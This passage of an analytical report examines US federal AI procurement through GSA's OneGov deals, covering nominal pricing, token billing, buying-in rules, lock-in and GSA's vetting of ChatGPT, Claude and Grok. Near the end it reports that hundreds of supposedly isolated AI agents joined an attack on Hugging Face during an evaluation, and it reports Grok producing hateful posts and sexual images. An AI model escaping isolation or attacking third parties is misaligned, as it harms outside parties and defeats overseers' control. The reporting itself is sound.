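An order at a nominal price is also weak evidence of demand, because an office that expected to use ChatGPT every day and one that was only mildly curious would have placed the same order. If each of the 120 orders cost a dollar, the suppliers collected about $120 in total. Smeltzer told FedScoop in August 2026 that some agencies had used the OneGov prices to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA. That is better evidence of demand, since those agencies took the trouble to bargain, but she did not say how many there were.

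The companies' figures are also hard to interpret. In August a spokesperson for OpenAI said it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government. In September the company again gave a figure of more than a million, but this counted employees with access, who may not all be users. OpenAI also said the new deal expanded access to about 23 million people, which is roughly the number of government workers whose employers may now buy at the discount. Most of those employers have not yet ordered anything.

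Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude. It also reports that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February and that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. Anthropic did not publish the starting number for either figure. In February, the Trump administration directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The eightfold growth may therefore be measured from an unusually low point.

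Evidence that the tools save time comes mostly from state governments. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) cites a Pennsylvania pilot in which employees saved an average of 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, and a North Carolina pilot in which 85% of participants had a positive experience. OpenAI did not explain how Pennsylvania measured the time. Anthropic cites a four-week pilot with 34 software developers in Utah agencies, 71% of whom reported saving at least 20 hours, but BusinessToday notes that nobody has independently verified that figure. Small pilots with volunteers do not show what happens when a department gives a chatbot to 28,000 people who did not volunteer. The federal offers could have shown this, but GSA reported only access, orders and savings.

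### From a dollar to a meter

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped selling to the government at nominal prices and moved to consumption-based pricing, which charges for the amount of text a model processes. Suppliers count that text in tokens, which are often a word or part of a word. They charge for both what the user sends and what the model writes, so summarizing a long report costs much more than answering a one-line question.

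OpenAI's new agreement began on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. It takes 50% off token use, with no platform fee or minimum order. Courts, Congress, and state, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. OpenAI also gave agencies half off some uses of Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform. Anthropic followed on 27 October with 40% off, also without a minimum, for federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Its discount covers the chat products and the API, which lets an agency's own software call Claude directly. Agencies could buy from Anthropic immediately, and the company expected to add sales through cloud providers in the following months.

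Under the new prices, an agency's bill depends on how much its staff use the tools. Suppose the 5,000-person agency gives everyone ChatGPT. At half price, it will pay more than the old $191 per user if the average employee uses more than $382 worth of tokens a year at full price, or about $32 a month. At exactly $382, the agency's bill is $955,000, the same as under the old license. If staff use half as much, the bill is $477,500. If they hardly use it, the agency pays almost nothing, whereas the old license cost $191 even for an employee who never logged in.

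The bill is hard to predict. Wilkinson reported that the analyst firm Gartner blames suppliers for not being transparent about how they calculate and bill token use. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. GSA recommends that agencies set usage limits and regularly review consumption reports. It also described OpenAI's agreement as "stable, discounted pricing", but the discount it announced is a fixed percentage, and it did not say whether OpenAI may change the token price to which that percentage applies.

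Anthropic's savings estimate shows how far the deals have moved from a token payment. The company says its new discount should save the government $1 billion. If that is 40% of the full price, the full price is $2.5 billion, and Anthropic expects governments to pay the remaining $1.5 billion. This calculation is rough because Anthropic did not state the period or method behind its estimate. Savings under a percentage discount grow with spending, so an agency that doubles its use of Claude will double both its reported savings and its bill.

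Google has kept its nominal price. Its 47-cent offer expired on 15 November, and two days later GSA posted an extension to 28 February 2027, as Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Google declined to comment and GSA did not respond, so the reason is unknown. Google may simply need more time to agree a successor. It can also wait more easily, because it earns money from the same agencies on cloud services and office software.

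GSA now also charges a platform fee plus the cost of use for USAi, its own platform where agencies can try out AI models.

### What each side said it wanted

GSA's explanation of the nominal prices changed over the year. In August 2025 it said that the OpenAI and Anthropic offers would make agencies more efficient, improve their decisions and show American leadership in AI. It did not call either offer a trial. In September 2026, with OpenAI's dollar price about to end, Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said that agencies had "wanted the ability to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". By then agencies were describing the deals the same way. Geoffrey Sage, who works on procurement at NASA, said that OneGov had been "tremendous in order to really prove value".

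Trying a chatbot before paying for it is sensible, especially when nobody knows how useful it will be in a particular office. The one-dollar deals also let agencies experiment for a year without a long purchasing process. GSA may have learned which kinds of work benefited, but it did not include any such findings when it announced the paid deals that followed.

OpenAI said it wanted public servants to spend less time on paperwork and to "help shape how AI is used". It set up a user community for federal employees and offered training through its own academy and two consulting firms. It promised not to train its models on agencies' data, but it could still learn from what federal workers chose to tell it.

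Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) presented the dollar price as a way to remove cost barriers, and Anthropic hoped that other companies would take similar steps. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in GSA's announcement that wider access would help the federal workforce "maintain our competitive advantage".

Neither company mentioned future revenue when it announced its offer, but Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) concluded on the day of Anthropic's announcement that both companies were betting on profitable government contracts later. Smeltzer has since said that prices will "eventually increase", and both companies were charging by the token within 15 months. Free trials normally work this way, and a company can want later sales and also want to help civil servants.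 But the prospect of later sales gave both companies a commercial reason to accept a near-zero price, apart from any prestige that a federal customer brought them.

When the two chief executives thanked the government, Altman said that OpenAI was "delivering on President Trump's AI Action Plan", the administration's July 2025 AI strategy, while Amodei spoke of America's AI leadership without naming the president. GSA praised both companies. Gruenbaum, its purchasing commissioner, counted Anthropic among "America's best AI companies", and Rigas called the Claude deal proof that the United States was adopting AI "boldly, responsibly, and at scale".

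Six months after that praise, the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. But by August 2026, GSA was offering Claude for a dollar in its catalog and describing the offer as support for the administration's AI Action Plan.

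## Are near-free offers lawful, and do they lock agencies in?

Offering agencies a year of ChatGPT or Claude for a dollar was probably legal despite the price, although nobody has ruled on the merits. Whether the offers left agencies dependent on the suppliers is a separate question. It also matters to safety critics, because an agency that cannot easily leave a supplier has little bargaining power to get the stricter terms those critics want at renewal.

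### Buying-in

Critics suspect a tactic that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, calls "buying-in". FAR's *3.501-1 Definition* describes it as "submitting an offer below anticipated costs" in the expectation of making the money back later, either by raising the contract amount after winning or through follow-on contracts "at artificially high prices".

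That wording comes from the codified text as of March 2026. The Trump administration began rewriting the FAR in 2025, and agencies have been adopting the new text one by one ahead of formal rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). The rule-writers say they kept Part 3, which contains the buying-in rule, "with minimal deletions", as quoted in the law firm Schwabe's *FAR Council Releases Revisions to Parts 3, 17, and 45*.

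The FAR does not forbid buying-in. Under FAR's *3.501-2 General*, contracting officers must stop a supplier from recovering its losses through change orders or through "follow-on contracts subject to cost analysis". They should also seek a price commitment covering as much of the program as practical, for example through a multiyear contract or options priced in advance. When losing bidders complain that the winner bid below cost, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that also hears contract disputes, has likewise long held that a company may choose to lose money on a fixed-price contract if it can do the work.

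The dollar offers clearly fit the first half of the definition, since a dollar cannot pay for the computing that thousands of users need. The second half is harder to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic surely expected to charge more later, but a price 40% or 50% below the commercial rate is hard to call artificially high.

The safeguard against recovering losses is also weak here because agencies rarely do cost analysis, which examines what a product costs the seller to provide, for ordinary commercial software. They compare market prices instead. OpenAI could therefore earn back the cost of providing its product for a dollar that year without anyone breaking the rule.

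GSA did the least to secure a commitment on future prices. The published terms of the August 2025 offers set a price for one year and none for the next, so GSA had to negotiate the second price after agencies had given the tools to millions of people.

### Voluntary services and gifts

A federal statute, 31 U.S.C. 1342, bars officials from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress wanted to prevent people from working for an agency without a contract and then billing it. GAO therefore distinguishes voluntary services from gratuitous ones, for which the provider agrees in writing beforehand not to claim payment. In 2007 it applied that reasoning to event planners who charged agencies nothing and earned their money elsewhere, and found their no-cost contracts lawful.

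A one-dollar order is even safer legally, because the agency has a written agreement, owes a dollar, and cannot be unexpectedly billed for the rest. Microsoft's free year of Copilot is closer to the legal limit, but the company also agreed to that price in advance.

The gift rules probably don't apply either, because a discount written into a contract is part of the price. An agency generally needs permission from Congress to accept a gift, since donors could otherwise pay for things that Congress had declined to fund. Separate ethics rules limit gifts to individual employees, but they exclude anything the government obtains under a contract. Avoiding the gift rules may be one reason the companies charge a dollar or 47 cents instead of nothing, though that is only a guess. The rules are meant to address the worry that a generous supplier gains influence, and that worry applies about as much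 to a one-dollar license as to a free one.

### The one legal challenge

Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI tools to government, filed protests with GAO against the ChatGPT and Claude offers on 15 August 2025. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, is a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force. A week later it also protested against Google's 47-cent offer. According to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025), it argued that the deals broke commercial pricing rules, avoided competition, fell short of security requirements and risked lock-in. Its main grounds did not include voluntary services or gifts.

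GAO dismissed the ChatGPT and Claude protests on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether their claims were true. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) gives two reasons. First, GSA had changed the price list in an existing contract, held by the reseller Carahsoft, rather than awarding a new one, and GAO does not review how agencies manage existing contracts. GAO makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only a company that could bid for that contract may invoke it. Second, Ask Sage sells through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier that could not invoke the exception. GAO used almost the same words in its decision on the Claude protest.

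This leaves a gap in who can challenge the offers. Ask Sage competes with OpenAI for the same agencies, and GAO acknowledged that the offers might hurt its sales, but said that this was the wrong kind of interest. A rival reseller might have standing, but it would have less reason to care which chatbot agencies choose. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) quotes Chaillan complaining of "exploitative loopholes". He has a stake in the outcome, but the phrase is fair as a description of the procedure.

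The competition rules also require very little for a one-dollar order. GSA instructs agencies to collect quotes, but for the smallest Schedule purchases, a contracting officer can order from any contractor on the Schedule that can meet the need, according to *RFO 8.4 / GSAR 538.7103* (2026), a guide for vendors. At the old price, an agency with 5,000 staff would have had to seek competition before spending $955,000 on ChatGPT licenses. At one dollar, it could give ChatGPT to all of them without comparing vendors.

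The case also produced some support for GSA's claimed savings. GSA told GAO that Carahsoft had listed ChatGPT since June 2024, although GSA announced OpenAI's addition to the Schedule only in August 2025. Agencies could therefore have bought ChatGPT at an ordinary price for 14 months before the dollar offer, and some of the claimed savings may reflect real spending that the offer replaced. Claude had been listed only since July 2025.

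The FAR rewrite would move bid protests from GAO toward the agencies involved, according to FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process*. A company in Ask Sage's position might then have to file its complaint with GSA, the agency it is complaining about.

### How a cheap trial becomes hard to leave

A buyer is locked in when switching suppliers would cost so much that it stays even if the price rises. Chaillan said the dollar deals were "100% designed" to produce lock-in. *The coming AI reckoning*, by the procurement lawyer Michael Garland (2026), gives the fullest account of how this could happen.

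Lock-in starts with habit, as staff learn one chatbot's quirks, save their prompts and get used to its manner. Garland predicts that chatbots, which developers tune to please their users, will create an attachment that ordinary software does not. He asks whether a renewal will feel like "a procurement decision or a divorce", but offers no evidence from agencies.

The agency may then adapt a model to its own work (fine-tuning), index its documents so that the model can search them, or set up agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. It can export its documents and chats fairly easily, but much of what it builds works only on the supplier's platform. Garland compares these tools to car parts that fit only one chassis, because the agency owns them but cannot use them anywhere else. By the time the price rises, leaving means rebuilding them all and retraining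 the staff.

Garland warns that after 30 years a dollar deal might become something like the Department of Veterans Affairs' Microsoft contract, signed in April 2025 and worth $930 million a year. The comparison helps show what incumbency is worth, but that contract covers a whole department's Microsoft software, and a chatbot is a much smaller purchase.

The one-dollar year looks less dangerous than Garland's account implies, because the offers generally covered the chat products and left out the API. Garland and Chaillan both object to that omission, since an agency with an API could build a system that sends each request to whichever company's model it prefers. But agencies without an API also had less opportunity to build the deep integrations that are hardest to move, so the trial mostly created habits. Anthropic's new agreement includes the API, so expensive forms of lock-in are more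 likely to develop now that agencies are paying.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had anticipated the risk of lock-in in its memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025. OMB told agencies to consider data portability and interoperability before buying AI, and to put protections in their contracts, including terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge to the agency, licensing rights and transparent pricing. These requirements applied to new solicitations from about October 2025, too late for the first one-dollar offers. Those offers would have done poorly on transparent pricing, since nobody outside the negotiations could see what the second year would cost.

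Portability clauses offer only limited protection against lock-in. Garland points out that no common standard exists for moving a fine-tuned system from one company's platform to another, so an agency can't write one into a contract. He contrasts this with email, where engineers agreed on an open standard in 1982, before any commercial provider was large enough to block it.

### What the bill looks like after the dollar

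Suppose an agency with 5,000 staff paid OpenAI $1 for the first year and then moved to the new terms, which charge no license fee and halve the token price. The example below assumes 220 working days a year and list prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. These prices are illustrative, not OpenAI's actual prices.

A light user asks five short questions a day. Each question uses 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens and costs 1.75 cents at list price, for a total of $19.25 a year. A heavy user asks 20 questions a day about long documents, each using 20,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, which costs $605 a year.

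| Who uses it, and how | Agency's yearly bill at half price |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff are light users | $48,000 |
| 4,500 light users, 500 heavy users | $195,000 |
| All 5,000 staff are heavy users | $1,513,000 |
| 4,450 light users, 500 heavy users, 50 developers running coding agents | $744,000 |

In the second case, a tenth of the staff account for nearly 80% of the bill, the pattern Forrester analyst Tracy Woo warned about. The last case assumes that each developer's agents read 20 million tokens a day, because an agent may reread the same files repeatedly while it works. Usage by fifty people, 1% of the staff, then costs more than everyone else's combined. Gartner expects much higher costs. In a June 2026 press release that Wilkinson links to, it predicted that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028.

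These figures explain why Gartner calls the costs hard to predict. An agency could owe $48,000 or $1.5 million with the same number of users, and it would not know which until people started working. Most agencies will probably land nearer the bottom of that range at first, since many employees with access to a chatbot hardly use it. The new terms are still a good deal for a light-use agency, which pays about a twentieth of what the old $191 licenses would have cost.

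The larger jump could come when the OpenAI agreement expires at the end of 2028. OpenAI is waiving a $15 monthly license fee per user, which would cost an agency of 5,000 people $900,000 a year. If OpenAI restored both the fee and the full token price, the light-use agency's annual bill would rise from $48,000 to about $996,000. OpenAI has not said it will do this, and a large customer would negotiate. But light users save far more from the waiver than from the advertised 50% discount, and both end with the agreement.

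### Have agencies become stuck?

The autumn renewals are the first test of whether the near-free offers lock agencies in. GSA renewed its agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic at higher prices. Wilkinson described agencies as already contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". But individual agencies place the orders, and a few weeks at the new prices is too short a time to see which of them leave.

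GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months as the introductory deals end, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. He said agencies were beginning to cap employees' token use, as private companies have. If he is right, agencies can still cut back when the price goes up, which counts against the stronger claims about lock-in. But agencies that use ChatGPT less may still be unable to replace it.

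Google's offer provides a better test of lock-in. An agency that dislikes OpenAI's new bill can move its staff to Gemini for 47 cents until the end of February 2027. If most agencies keep paying OpenAI anyway, either they find ChatGPT much better or switching is hard even after only a year of using a chatbot. Order data would not show which explanation is right, but a survey of the agencies that stayed could.

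Some evidence suggests that agencies can switch. The Transportation Department chose Google's office software under a five-year, $89 million contract, and GSA said the first users moved in about 22 days, according to FedScoop. Another 50,000 workers were due to follow. Executives at Google and Carahsoft credited the OneGov discount, so the case also illustrates how a promotional price can lead to a long paid contract.

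The Department of Health and Human Services, by contrast, announced in October 2026 that it intended to buy Claude models through a sole-source contract, one without competition, according to a Nextgov report cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). This could be a sign of lock-in, but officials may also have tried several models and thought Claude clearly the best for the job.

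GSA's main answer to the critics is that agencies don't have to buy anything. The new agreements have no minimum orders, and OpenAI's has no platform fee, so an agency can stop on any day and owe nothing more. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT* reported that GSA's Laura Stanton also invited more AI companies to join in order to "increase competition". GSA presents the 27-month term as more than two years of stable discounts, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*.

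Having no minimum order protects agencies from paying for unused software, a common source of waste, but not from the cost of rebuilding an AI agent elsewhere. A choice of suppliers helps most before an agency has built anything, and the promised stability still depends on OpenAI's list price. USAi, which had let agencies try models for free, began charging in September 2026, just as the cheap trials were ending.

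Some federal officials doubt that GSA can enforce the terms it negotiates. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, told FedScoop that an agency needs "the hammer" itself if it wants a contractor to meet its goals. Lawrence Hale of GSA replied that agencies still deal directly with the AI companies, and that GSA settles pricing, terms and accountability beforehand. Enforcement matters when an agency wants to leave a supplier, because it will need that supplier's help to move its work.

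Justin Herman of Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, recommends fixed-price contracts tied to results because, he argues, contracts based only on consumption encourage more of it. Thomas suggests that agencies consider open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, though many come from foreign developers and are therefore restricted in federal use. An agency that ran its own model would depend less on OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would need staff to maintain it.

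## What did the government check before it put its name to these products?

GSA's name on a chatbot is informative to an outsider only if GSA examined the product first, which it did to some extent. When GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the Schedule in August 2025, officials said they had vetted the systems for performance and security, according to CDO Magazine's *US Adds OpenAI, Google, Anthropic to Approved Federal AI Vendor List* (2025). Gruenbaum, the purchasing commissioner, said in GSA's announcement that the agency was focused on models that "prioritize truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias".

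Safety critics mostly worry that people will misuse a model, for example to break into computer systems, that a model will deceive its users or developers, or that developers will lose control of a model that acts on its own. The federal checks address misuse in places but hardly address deception or loss of control.

### Data security and contract terms

FedRAMP reviews a service's security, not the dangers of the model, and sales began before the reviews were complete. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were still waiting for authorization and reached agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. When xAI joined OneGov that September, GSA (2025) promised agencies only an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP-aligned subscriptions. A year later, GSA's new OpenAI agreement covered models "including those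 in FedRAMP-authorized environments", which implies that some models are still outside them.

GSA also negotiates what a supplier may do with government data, and it said its own "AI terms and conditions" would help safeguard that data under the 2026 agreement. These terms are very important to an agency that handles tax returns, but they don't make a model less dangerous.

In February 2026 GSA drafted a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, whose title resembles that of an older federal clause on protecting contractors' information systems. The first term defined in the draft is "American AI Systems", meaning those developed and produced in the United States, so GSA evidently cared where a model came from.

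### GSA's own tests

GSA's model testing came closest to addressing the critics' concerns. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, described the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Testers run a model first without a system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user's question), then with an ordinary one, and then with a hostile one. They study whether the model produces hate speech, how well it withstands attacks, and whether it performs as its maker advertised. A safety board considers the results. GSA approves models by "family", so Grok 3 and Grok 4 went through together.

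This kind of testing, known as red-teaming, is relevant to misuse because it measures how easily a user can get a model to do something it should refuse. But a model that avoids hate speech may still be good at cyberattacks. Whitman did not describe any test of whether a model could break into a network, mislead its testers or evade human control. GSA may have run such tests without mentioning them. It did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it was evaluating the models' capacity to spread misinformation.

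The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks. But GSA cited no results from the center when it announced the Grok deal or the 2026 OpenAI agreement.

GSA has a more thorough process for the AI that its own staff use. Under GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024), an AI Safety Team reviews each proposed use. One member summarizes the proposal in their own words and presents it to the rest, who look for privacy problems, bias, security holes and unintended consequences. A board of senior executives then decides on any use that could affect people's safety or rights. The plan covers only GSA's own use of AI, and other agencies make their own decisions about what they buy through GSA.

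### What other agencies have to check

In April 2025, OMB set the rules for those decisions in memorandum M-25-21. They are strictest for "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Before such a use, an agency must test the system, assess its likely impact and arrange human oversight. If the agency cannot reduce the risks enough, it must stop using the system. The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to make sure the AI they buy meets the same standards.

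An office would have to do all of this if it let ChatGPT recommend whose disability benefits to cut, but not if its staff used ChatGPT to summarize reports. When a department gives a chatbot to all its staff, there is no single use to assess, and most of what people do with it will not count as high-impact. OMB wrote the rules mainly to protect the public from bad official decisions, and an agency could follow all of them without asking whether a model might deceive the people overseeing it.

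GSA nonetheless said that the first OpenAI deal "directly supports" OMB's memorandum M-25-21. The deal does support the aim stated at the start of the memorandum's title, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*.

### The order on "woke AI"

The administration did have a firm view on bias in the models. On 23 July 2025, about two weeks before GSA listed the three chatbots, Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking models are those that prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that the repercussions of selling the government a model that did not meet these requirements were "pretty harsh".

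A truth-seeking requirement concerns what a model tells users about subjects such as history, science and politics. A model could answer every such question accurately and still conceal what it had done while carrying out a task unsupervised.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), the Pentagon had a different requirement, that suppliers permit every lawful use of their models, which xAI accepted and Anthropic refused. The administration's order to stop using Claude followed that refusal, so it is not evidence that Claude had failed a safety check.

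### How Grok got its 42-cent deal

GSA staff met xAI representatives on 4 June 2025. A month later Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI removed the instruction, apologized and blamed an update to its code. House Democrats wrote to GSA to ask about its work with Grok, including whether the government was boosting Musk's businesses and whether it was following cybersecurity programs such as FedRAMP.

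GSA's first dollar deals, announced in August, did not include xAI. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cited a Wired report whose sources believed that GSA had dropped a planned xAI deal because of the posts. GSA would not confirm this, and told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". If Wired's sources were right, Grok's behavior delayed the government's endorsement of xAI by about six weeks.

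Accounts differ on why GSA changed its position on Grok. Wired later reported that GSA's leaders had told staff the White House wanted Grok back on the Schedule as soon as possible, according to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*. A GSA official told FedScoop, in *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, that the AI safety team had tried to reproduce the July problems in Grok 3 and Grok 4, tested for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. According to the official, the office of the chief data officer then concluded that Grok 4 was usable within the team's guidelines.

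Both accounts could be true, since an agency under pressure can still run an honest test. GSA could have settled the matter by publishing the results. It did not mention the tests when it announced the deal on 25 September. It quoted Musk as saying that "thanks to President Trump and his administration" his company's AI was now available to every federal agency.

### The letters to OMB

On 28 August, while the deal was still in doubt, more than 30 advocacy groups wrote to Russell Vought, the director of OMB, asking him to bar Grok from all federal work. Most of the groups oppose many of Trump's policies (Axios, 2025), but they based their argument on his own order. Public Citizen (2025), the consumer group that organized the letter, listed Grok outputs that were neither truthful nor neutral, including claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, doubts about the Holocaust's death toll and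 denial of climate change. The groups also complained that xAI had published no safety tests, and said no language model should be trusted with federal work until Congress passed strong rules.

Basing the argument on the order was clever, because an administration that rejected the argument would seem to be dismissing its own policy. But it also narrowed the case, because the order is about bias and accuracy. Those are good grounds for objecting to a chatbot that praises Hitler, but much weaker grounds for objecting to a polite, accurate one that can write malware.

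The groups wrote again on 29 October, after GSA had signed the deal. In Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), they asked OMB to suspend Grok until somebody had checked its compliance, say whether anyone had evaluated it against the order, publish any safety tests, and explain the contract to Congress and the public. They also quoted Kratsios, who had told Senator Jacky Rosen that the examples of Grok's antisemitism she confronted him with "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate".

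Public Citizen called this an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs violated the order. Kratsios condemned the examples, but he did not say that buying Grok would break the rules. GSA presumably held that the posts came from the version on X, which had a faulty instruction, and that the model it tested afterwards was acceptable. This defense is coherent, but the public has no way to check it.

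In late December 2025 Grok began producing sexualized images of women and children at users' request. Researchers later estimated that it had made more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI*, sent on 2 February 2026, argued that M-25-21 now required agencies to stop using Grok. It asked for a formal investigation and for the legal basis on which Grok remained available. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen wrote in Lawfare that federal policy requires agencies to reassess a system that presents a serious risk, rather than rely on an earlier approval.

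The groups told Decrypt that OMB never answered the August and October letters. GSA could have replied that M-25-21 governs agencies' use of AI, and that listing a model in a catalog does not count as use. That would be a fair reading of the memorandum, but GSA would be conceding that nobody had to apply it to Grok before GSA offered the model to the whole government.

### What officials knew

On 10 February 2026, six Democratic senators, including Jon Ossoff and Adam Schiff, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about his department's plans for Grok (Clifford 2026, *Grok Bot Usage By Defense Department Queried By Senate Democrats*). The Pentagon had given xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Within two weeks of the letter, Axios reported that the Pentagon had agreed to let xAI into its classified systems.

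The Wall Street Journal's report on 27 February was the most damaging because it revealed doubts inside the government. A GSA team that studies AI had reported to top officials that Grok's safety failures were not confined to unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". People familiar with the matter told the Journal that GSA had kept Grok off its USAi trial platform, largely because of safety concerns, although officials had been told to put xAI's logo there. They also said that Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, had resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought. His team had questioned whether Grok was aligned with government ethics and standards.

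Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The Journal relied on unnamed people for much of it. The National Security Agency found particular security concerns with Grok in November 2024, before xAI had released Grok 3 or Grok 4. When the Journal looked, USAi offered neither Grok nor OpenAI's models, so a model's absence from the platform proves little by itself. The GSA team's own written finding is stronger evidence. "Unsafe compliance" means that a model does harmful things when a user asks, the risk critics call misuse.

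Gruenbaum did not dispute the finding. He said GSA had "followed established procedures" and would keep Grok on the Schedule. The Pentagon's spokesman called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies". In this case, someone checked and found a problem that safety critics would recognize, but the endorsement stayed in place. GSA was offering every agency a model that it reportedly considered too unsafe for its own testing platform.

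Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth on 15 March to ask whether the Pentagon had required fixes for the problems that GSA and the NSA had identified, and whether it had put Grok through the usual testing for defense purchases. She requested answers by 30 March. In May the Pentagon named xAI among seven companies whose models it would use on classified networks.

Civilian agencies were much less interested in Grok. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined the federal inventory of AI uses for 2025, which leaves out the Pentagon. Of more than 400 uses that named a supplier, 234 involved OpenAI's technology (including Microsoft Copilot), 33 Google's, 26 Anthropic's and three xAI's. These counts are rough because agencies leave the supplier blank on many entries, but the gap is wide. The Department of Veterans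 Affairs also turned down a Grok product because it did not meet the department's requirements, according to a person familiar with the bid.

The Agriculture Department has sponsored xAI's application for FedRAMP High, the authorization for the most sensitive unclassified data. OMB has not barred Grok, and in November 2026 GSA was still offering it at the nominal price.

### Two weeks before the new OpenAI deal

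The same question applies to the 2026 agreement with OpenAI, which covers a far more widely used product. On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. On 1 September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its own safety framework. GSA announced the new agreement on 10 September.

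The attack is an example of what critics mean by loss of control, and the Critical rating concerns misuse. GSA mentioned neither in its announcement. It did not name Astra either, and referred only to "ChatGPT models", FedRAMP environments and protecting government data. OpenAI named Astra in its own announcement and promised public servants the model "with strong safeguards".

This sequence does not show that GSA ignored the danger. A GSA official had previewed new AI deals weeks earlier, so negotiators had probably settled most of the terms before September. GSA may have questioned OpenAI privately, and a press release about discounts would be unlikely to report the answers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, not working for a federal agency. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so an ordinary civil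 servant should not get the capabilities behind the rating.

Some officials want those capabilities, because a model that is dangerous for finding security holes can also help the people who have to close them. The agreement's discount on Daybreak covers cyber defense tools, which MeriTalk reported were for verified government bodies.

GSA has not made clear whether anyone tested Astra before agencies could order it. Whitman did not explain when a new model counts as a new family. If GSA treats Astra as covered by an earlier approval of OpenAI's models, Astra may have reached agencies without a new review.

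### "Buying is not certifying"

GSA's best defense is that it runs a catalog. OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* tells agencies that each one "places and funds its own order", and that agency is responsible for reviewing the risks of its planned use. This division makes sense because whether a model is suitable depends on the job. The Journal reported that some officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games. A model that readily produces hostile statements might suit that work but not a benefits office.

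The Grok figures partly support this defense. GSA offered the model to everyone, and almost no civilian agency took it beyond a pilot. But agencies may have passed over Grok simply because other models were better. A Pentagon source told Reuters that it was "just not the best model out there". OpenAI's models are popular, so agencies have less reason to hesitate over them, and low uptake would be less likely to reveal a problem with Astra.

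GSA has also made stronger claims about its vetting than a catalog owner needs to. In August 2025 it described its "uncompromising evaluation standards" and said its mission was to ensure that every federal AI tool meets "the highest standards of security, reliability, and trustworthiness". It told companies that a place on the Schedule was a "trusted path into the federal marketplace". Given these claims, GSA can hardly object when people take a listing as a judgment on the product.

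Leaving the review to each agency also assumes that each agency can do one. One of the few civilian bodies to try Grok was the Election Assistance Commission, a small agency that helps states run elections. It told Reuters in May 2026 that its evaluation was "ongoing". GSA had already completed a report on the same model, but according to the Journal, the report went only to GSA's own top officials.

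## How could a president's praise or a federal contract make a company more legitimate?

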